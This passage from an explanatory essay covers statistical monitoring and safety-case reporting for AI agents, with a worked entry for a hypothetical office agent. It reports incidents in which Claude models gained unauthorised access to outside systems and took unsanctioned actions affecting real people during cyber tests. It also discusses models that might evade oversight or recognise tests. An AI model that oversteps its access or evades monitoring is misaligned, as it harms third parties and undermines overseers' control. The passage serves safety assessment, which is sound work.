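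Podkopaev and Ramdas allow every case after deployment to have a different distribution, but they assume that the cases are independent. Extending their method to an agent that influences its inputs would require replacing each case's expected loss with its expected loss given the history. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise suggests monitoring language models for changes in the distribution of each result given the past.

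A running average also reacts slowly. Suppose the office agent does harm in 0.1% of its first 10,000 episodes, then fraudsters discover a weakness and the rate rises to 2%. Even if the developer knows every probability exactly, the average since deployment doesn't pass 0.5% for another 2,667 episodes, about 53 of them harmful. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure shortens the delay by starting a new test at each episode.

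### Telling harmless shifts from harmful ones

A *conformal test martingale* is a bet against exchangeability instead of against a failure rate. For each new case, the monitor computes a p-value $p$, the share of cases so far, including the new one, that score at least as high as the new one, with ties broken at random. If the cases are exchangeable, $p$ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. To bet on unusually high scores, the monitor can multiply its stake by $1.5-p$, which averages 1 under exchangeability. A p-value of 0.02 multiplies the stake by 1.48, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6.

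Such a monitor reacts to any change, good or bad. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) reweights the earlier cases by an estimated likelihood ratio, as in conformal prediction for a known shift in inputs. If the weights account for the change, the p-values stay uniform and the stake doesn't grow. A second martingale tracks only the inputs, and comparing the two suggests a cause.

| Inputs-only martingale | Main martingale | Diagnosis |
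|---|---|---|
| Grows | No alarm | Mild change in inputs, corrected by the weights |
| Grows | Alarm | Change in inputs too large to correct |
| Stays low | Alarm | Same inputs, but different outcomes for them |

In a test on medical spending data, the researchers changed the mix of patients in a way that made prediction easier. The standard martingale raised an alarm although coverage had improved. WATCH raised no alarm, and its prediction intervals became narrower.

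When outcomes changed for the same inputs, WATCH needed an average of 116 to 190 cases to detect the change, depending on the dataset, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk tracking needed 537 to 803. Both methods had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Most of WATCH's advantage came from this strict limit. When the requirement was loosened to an average of 20,000 cases before a false alarm, WATCH needed 102, 156 and 143 cases on the three datasets, and the fastest version of risk tracking needed 111, 154 and 193.

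WATCH allows less dependence between cases than the betting alarm does. Prinster and colleagues originally stated their theorem without limiting how cases depend on each other, then found a counterexample with three observations. The corrected theorem allows a new case to depend on which cases came before, but not on their order. An agent can easily break this condition, since a colleague's next email usually answers the agent's latest message. WATCH may then raise an alarm because of ordinary conversation, even if harm has not increased.

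### Recalibrating as data accumulate

Developers often recalibrate whenever new cases arrive. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026) show in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* that this weakens the usual guarantees. At any one sample size, a developer can choose a threshold that keeps the true error rate within the target with 90% probability. But if the developer keeps adding cases and recalibrating this way, the true error rate will almost surely exceed the target repeatedly.

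The method picks the least cautious threshold whose average loss on the calibration data is at most $\alpha-\gamma_n$, where $\alpha$ is the target and the safety margin $\gamma_n$ shrinks slightly more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$. With 90% probability, every threshold in the sequence meets the target. For 1,000 cases and a 10% target, the margins are as follows.

| Guarantee | Largest error rate allowed on the calibration data |
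|---|---|
| On average over calibration sets | 9.9% |
| For this calibration set, with 90% probability | 7.6% |
| For every calibration set as the data grow, with 90% probability | 6.6% |

Hultberg and colleagues prove that no fixed sequence of margins that shrinks at a faster rate would work. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their prediction sets matched the size of those from the single-sample method with only modestly more calibration data. Strict targets require more data. By their formula, a payment gate with a 0.1% target and 95% confidence would have to send every payment for review until it had about 7,200 calibration cases.

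This method corrects for repeated looks at the data but not for dependence. Hultberg et al. assume that calibration cases are i.i.d. and that deployment cases either follow the same distribution or differ from it by a known likelihood ratio. These assumptions do not hold if each new threshold changes how colleagues use the agent.

### Missing labels, late alarms and irreversible harm

All these methods require accurate records of what happened. If the employer notices only half of the office agent's harmful episodes, a true rate of 1% looks like 0.5%, and the betting alarm takes at least 1,194 episodes on average to sound, instead of 213. If the employer notices only a third, the stake tends to shrink and the alarm may never sound.

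Labels can also be missing because of the system's own decisions. An employer may learn for certain whether a payment was fraudulent only if someone reviews it, and the gate decides which payments are reviewed. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which a system receives the true answer only when it declines to predict and requests that answer. The method aims to limit both errors and requests. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces missing labels with a second model's estimates of the first model's errors, so the alarm's reliability depends on how accurate those estimates remain after the shift.

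If a language model acts as the judge that supplies the labels, an update to that model can look like a change in the agent. To distinguish the two, Li proposes in *Who Drifted* that the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of examples that people have already labelled. The agent can't affect those examples, so a change in their scores must come from the judge. When Li switched the judge from one version of Google's Gemini to another, a second betting test on these examples detected the change in all 60 runs. The check doesn't find errors that the judge has made from the start.

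Even with perfect labels, the betting alarm can't sound before the second harmful episode. Monitoring within an episode can sometimes act sooner. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a method that scores an agent's work after each step and bets that the episode is heading for failure, so that the developer can stop it partway. The developer has to estimate the odds from the scores of past successes and failures, so the limit on how often the method stops a good episode is no longer exact and holds only with high probability over the calibration sample. The method does not limit how often it misses a bad episode.

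A good record also does not limit the probability of harm in the next episode. The bound from 3,000 clean episodes can hold even if $p_t$ is nearly zero in all of them and close to 1 in episode 3,001, which could happen if an attacker finds an email that works at that point. Adaptive conformal inference would respond to a miss there by making later prediction sets slightly larger. That is reasonable when misses are frequent and do little harm, but if the agent has published the company's confidential files, no later adjustment can make them confidential again.

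## What a safety case should report about its assumptions

Monitoring can't undo the publication of confidential files, so before the office agent is released, someone has to decide whether the evidence for its safety is good enough. A safety case should give that person the evidence and the reasoning that connects it to the conclusion, including the parts that might be wrong.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

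*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure of a safety case. A *claim* is a true-or-false statement about the system. *Evidence* is material that establishes facts, such as test results. An *argument* is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. For the office agent, the evidence is a record of 3,000 clean episodes, and the claim might be that fewer than 1% of deployment episodes cause harm. The argument consists of the zero-failure bound and the linking assumption.

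A safety case can easily omit the argument that connects its evidence to its claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises a published template for cybersecurity safety cases in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence. Without that argument, readers cannot examine the assumption that links the evidence to the claim.

A *defeater* is a reason the argument might fail. For the office agent, one defeater is that real colleagues might approve more dubious payments than the simulated ones did. The developer can answer it by showing that the doubt is unfounded, by changing the system or by weakening the claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends that the search for defeaters include people from outside the company whose explicit goal is to find flaws, because developers have blind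 spots about their own systems.

The claim that the test cases represent deployment needs separate evidence, because the test results can't support it. Kaur shows that a clean test is compatible with a harm rate close to 100% in use if all the harm happens in a situation that is very rare in the test and almost constant in use. It helps to split the claim up in the same way as the probability of an episode. The developer needs evidence that the opening tasks and starting states are similar, that the agent acts the same way in both settings, and that people and tools respond to it in the same way. Logs of past tasks are good evidence about the opening tasks but useless for the agent's behavior and the responses to it.

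### The items to report

A reader who wants to check the argument needs to know:

- what event the testers counted, and how they recognised it
- what they treated as one trial
- the exact numbers of trials and events, including any trials they left out
- which trials share a task, a template or a starting state
- who or what chose the inputs, and whether the choice depended on earlier results
- the version of the system, with its instructions, tools, memory and permissions
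- the linking assumption, as a number where possible
- the evidence for that assumption
- what observation would show it to be false
- when the claim lapses.

Even a count of events can be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found only three of them because it missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. A rate of three in 141,000 would therefore have had the wrong numerator and denominator. A wider search, of about 481 million transcripts, found no other cases as severe.

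The same incidents show why the list should include the tools a model actually has. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. A description of the intended setup would have been wrong about internet access, the feature that mattered most.

One sentence can give much of this information. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs, with internet access on and its usual cyber safeguards off. If the runs were independent, a reader can calculate a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 36% for the rate under those conditions. The reader also knows not to apply that range to the version with safeguards.

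A safety case should report missing data separately. METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI models, reviewed an Anthropic report that relied partly on a small survey of how people used a model. Anthropic's summary had counted one missing response as negative. In a small survey, one response can matter a great deal.

A safety case's expiry date matters most when someone else can change the system. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice. A safety case for the old version can then lapse without the application's owner knowing.

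Kaur's reporting template covers the first few items in more detail. Developers fill in its 22 fields once for each model and category of harm. The fields include two upper bounds: a Clopper–Pearson limit based on the actual counts and a second limit that allows for clustering. They also include how often the same test detects a model known to be dangerous. If a harm is so rare that no feasible test could rule it out, the developer should say so and name the other evidence the case relies on.

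The template is for red-team tests that found no harm, and only one of its fields compares the test inputs with deployment. It has no field for tools, for the way people respond to the system, or for an expiry date. Evidence for a linking assumption usually requires new measurements, whereas Kaur says that filling in the template largely means reporting numbers the developer already has.

Kaur also did a preliminary check of nine public documents about models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, dating from 2023 to May 2025. Only one result in them included exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials, presumably the 4 in 328 from the Claude 2 model card. None of the documents described how the trials depended on each other. The newest is a year and a half old, so the check is weak evidence about current practice.

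### A full entry for the office agent

Suppose the developer wants to offer the agent for three months to the companies whose task logs supplied the test pool. The numbers below are invented, but a real entry could take the same form.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | From January to March 2027, fewer than 1% of episodes cause harm. The claim excludes episodes in which someone deliberately attacks the agent. |
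| Event | The agent pays, sends or deletes something without the employee's authority. Two reviewers read every record. They caught all 60 harmful episodes that the developer had planted. |
| Trial unit | One episode, from the opening task to the last action. |
| Counts | 0 harmful episodes in 3,000. The developer fixed the number beforehand and left none out. |
| Clustering | The developer drew every task independently, ran it once, and restored the mailbox and files before each run. |
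| Choice of inputs | A random draw from the companies' task logs for autumn 2026. |
| System | One fixed version of the model, instructions and tools. No memory between tasks. At most one approval request per episode. Tasks that need an untested tool go to a person. |
| Linking assumption | No episode is more than 5 times as probable in deployment as in the test. |
| Evidence on tasks | Over the past year, no kind of task grew by more than a quarter from one quarter to the next. |
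| Evidence on responses | Simulated colleagues approved one dubious request in 100. In a trial, 300 real colleagues got one planted request each, and six approved it. |
| Evidence on the agent | In 500 supervised trial episodes, it took each kind of action about as often as in the test. |
| What would show it false | Colleagues approve more than 4% of the dubious requests that the developer plants each month, or a kind of task grows by more than a quarter. |
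| Lapses | On 31 March 2027, or as soon as the model, instructions, tools or customers change. |

The cap of 5 comes from the evidence on tasks and responses. Six approvals in 300 give an upper limit of 3.9% on the approval rate, so an episode with an approval is at most 3.9 times as probable as in the test. Multiplying by 1.25 for growth in that kind of task gives 4.9. The entry allows only one approval request per episode because with two, the response factor could be 3.9 × 3.9, or about 15.

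The calculation also assumes that nothing else differs. Comparing kinds of task can't reveal a change within one kind, and 500 trial episodes could easily miss a rare difference in the agent's behaviour. The simulated colleagues may be unrealistic in other ways too. Anthropic acknowledges that the simulated deployments in its own audits "are never perfect replicas of real ones". An outside challenger should start with these points, which the entry makes easy to find.

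The sensitivity table shows how the conclusion depends on the cap.

| Largest likelihood ratio | Upper bound on harm in deployment | Does the test support "below 1%"? | Clean episodes needed for "below 1%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | Yes | 299 |
| 5 | 0.5% | Yes | 1,497 |
| 20 | 2% | No | 5,990 |
| 100 | 10% | No | 29,956 |

The test no longer supports the claim once the cap passes 10, because 10 × 0.1% = 1%. The true rate might still be below 1%, but this test would not be a reason to believe it. The developer can also express this limit as an approval rate it can observe. With the factor of 1.25 for tasks, the cap reaches 10 when colleagues approve 8% of dubious requests, so the entry's warning level of 4% leaves some time to act.

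No cap covers situations that could not have occurred in the test. Suppose these make up at most a share $d$ of deployment episodes, while the ratio is at most $G$ for all the others. If the test bound is $b$, the two inequalities for differing distributions combine into

$$\text{harm rate in deployment}\le G\,b+d.$$

With $G=5$ and $d=0.3\%$, the bound is 0.8%. If $d$ is more than 0.5%, the test doesn't support the claim. The office agent's developer keeps untested tools out of this share by sending tasks that need them to a person.

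The entry also combines three limits that come from samples: the harm rate in the test, the approval rate, and the share of harmful episodes that reviewers catch. If each has 95% confidence, all three hold together with a confidence of only 85% or more. To get 95% overall, the developer can give each limit a third of the error allowance. The limits then become 0.14% for harm, 4.5% for approvals and 93% for detection, and the deployment bound is

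$$\frac{0.14\%\times4.5\times1.25}{0.93}\approx0.8\%.$$

The claim still holds, but by a much smaller margin than the 0.5% in the table suggests. It also depends on real harmful episodes being as easy to spot as the planted ones. If reviewers caught only half of the real ones, the test bound would double to 0.2%, and the evidence would no longer support the claim at a cap of 5.

If an entry consists only of the sentence "We ran 3,000 tests and saw no failures", a reader can't tell how the tests were run. The developer could have run 30 tasks 100 times each, counted 3,000 steps in 60 episodes, or picked the agent from 100 versions because of its clean record on these tests. The upper bounds per episode would then be as high as 9.5%, 4.9% and 0.25%, respectively. With a likelihood ratio of 5, they rise to 48%, 24% and 1.3%, and none of these supports "below 1%".

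### What developers report now

Published reports contain some of these items. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) builds its case about misaligned models from eight numbered claims. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Much of the case depends on this claim, because a lack of observed misbehaviour is reassuring only if a model would have had trouble hiding it. The report also lists as limitations that models might evade oversight better or recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that their capabilities might change suddenly with scale. These limitations are defeaters, though the report doesn't use that term.

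Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) assessed that case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk, a doubt that a positive control is meant to settle.

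The reason for a conclusion also determines when it stops being valid. A conclusion that rests on limited capabilities has to be checked again for every more capable model, even if the safeguards stay the same. Reviewers can tell which conclusions need this check only if the safety case distinguishes between limited capabilities and safeguards as reasons.

METR's May review had reached a similar verdict on a different part of an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of a model automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it found the report's evidence inadequate and relied instead on evidence that had appeared since the model's release. A developer can therefore reach a true conclusion with a poor argument, which becomes a problem when the developer reuses that argument for the next model.

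Other items appear here and there:

- **Expiry.** METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives an assessment window of four weeks.
- **Falsifiers.** Anthropic included a section on observations that could change its assessment in its April report on Claude Mythos Preview.
- **Claims the evidence can't support.** METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and reported that these were not enough to put an upper bound on the model's capabilities.
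- **A check after release.** OpenAI's comparison of its GPT-5.4 forecasts with measured rates comes closest to testing a linking assumption.

Outsiders often can't check the evidence even when it exists. METR had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers trying to judge this themselves lack much of what METR saw. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, defended the redactions in a letter to a parliamentary committee, saying that the information was commercially sensitive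 and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute. She thinks companies and outside investigators should produce and publish far more evidence before anyone tries to verify those claims. A developer could publish the counts, the trial unit and the linking assumption without revealing how it trained the model, although a description of tools and internal use might be more sensitive.

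### What regulators ask for

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) points out that Article 10(2)(d) of the EU's AI Act concerns assumptions about what data measure and represent. The provision applies to high-risk systems, including many that employers use for hiring. Voluntary guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, also covers *external validity*, meaning that a result holds for the people, settings and times in which the system will operate. The guidance recommends documenting assumptions and responding when people use a system outside the conditions in which it was validated.

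For general-purpose models, the main EU document is a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025. Signatories agree to explain in a report for each model why they consider its systemic risks acceptable, and to describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. They also agree to update the report if they have reason to think something has materially undermined the justification. These commitments cover falsifiers and expiry well. However, the Code doesn't require a numerical linking assumption, so a signatory could comply with a purely verbal account of why its tests resemble deployment.

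Mukundan and colleagues would go further with a "Validity Case" that ties each claim to a permitted use and sets out in advance what happens if the support for the claim fails. The institution might have to narrow the use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider decisions that relied on it. They focus on decisions about individuals, such as who gets a job, but the office agent's developer could likewise commit in advance to sending every payment for review once colleagues approve more than 8% of dubious requests.

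### Whether to put a number on confidence

The office agent's claim includes a figure of 1%, but an executive may also want to know how likely the whole argument is to be sound. Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate this for a seven-part fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in the fragment's main claim, they needed 99.3% confidence in each part, since $0.993^7\approx95\%$. They doubt that anyone can credibly reach such figures, especially for judgments about future events, and a complete safety case has many more parts.

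Their calculation assumes that the main claim needs every part and that the parts fail independently. If each of seven parts has 95% confidence, independence gives about 70% confidence in all seven together. Without independence, the figure could be as low as 65%, if no two parts could fail together, or as high as 95%, if all seven always failed together. When several claims share one premise, as in Anthropic's report, the doubts about them overlap, and nobody knows by how much.

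Barrett and colleagues suggest having language models play a panel of experts so that outsiders can reproduce the estimates, although the estimates could still be wrong. The group found that trying to produce numbers was useful mostly because it improved the safety case, and they recommend it for that reason despite the difficulties.

The sensitivity table avoids part of this problem by showing how different deployment would have to be from the test before the claim failed, instead of depending on someone's confidence that the test represents deployment. That threshold, a factor of 10, follows from arithmetic. People can still disagree about whether the real factor is below 10, but they can settle some of that disagreement by measuring approval rates and examining task logs. The table doesn't give a probability that the claim is true, so an executive who insists on one will have to rely on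 someone's judgment.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* raises the more basic objection that AI developers mostly write safety cases to justify a release, whereas safety engineers build them from the start of a system's development until its retirement. The paper compares this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not simply because test planes haven't crashed. It warns of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. It also cites a critic, Greenblatt, who thinks developers should collect evidence instead of writing safety cases.

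The objection applies to any entry that relies on a clean test alone. In the office agent's entry, the most reliable support for the linking assumption comes from design decisions. Resetting the mailbox, refusing untested tools and limiting approval requests all restrict how far deployment can differ from the test. A developer who waits until the week before release to write the entry can no longer make such choices and can only report what the agent does.

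The same choices favour narrow claims. Barrett and colleagues say a developer can either make a very strong claim, such as that a system poses no risk, and have low confidence in it, or make a weaker claim that states a probability of harm and have more confidence in it. The office agent's claim is of the weaker kind, and it covers only three months, known customers and episodes without attackers. Each of these limits removes a defeater that the developer couldn't have answered.

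But the limits don't remove the risk, because attackers will still send the agent emails. A decision to release the agent therefore needs either a second entry that treats whole campaigns as trials or a safeguard that works without such an entry. If the developer later gives the agent a memory, the 3,000 clean episodes will be evidence about a different system.
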